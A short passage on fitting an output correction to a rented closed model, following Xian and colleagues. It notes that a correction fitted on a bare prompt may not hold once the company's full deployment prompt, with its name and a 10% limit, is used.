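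A company that rents a closed model can't edit its activations, but it can fit a correction to the model's output, as Xian and colleagues do. The examples used to fit the correction have to come from the full prompt that the company will use in practice. A correction fitted to a bare prompt could fail once someone adds the company's name and a limit of 10% to that prompt.
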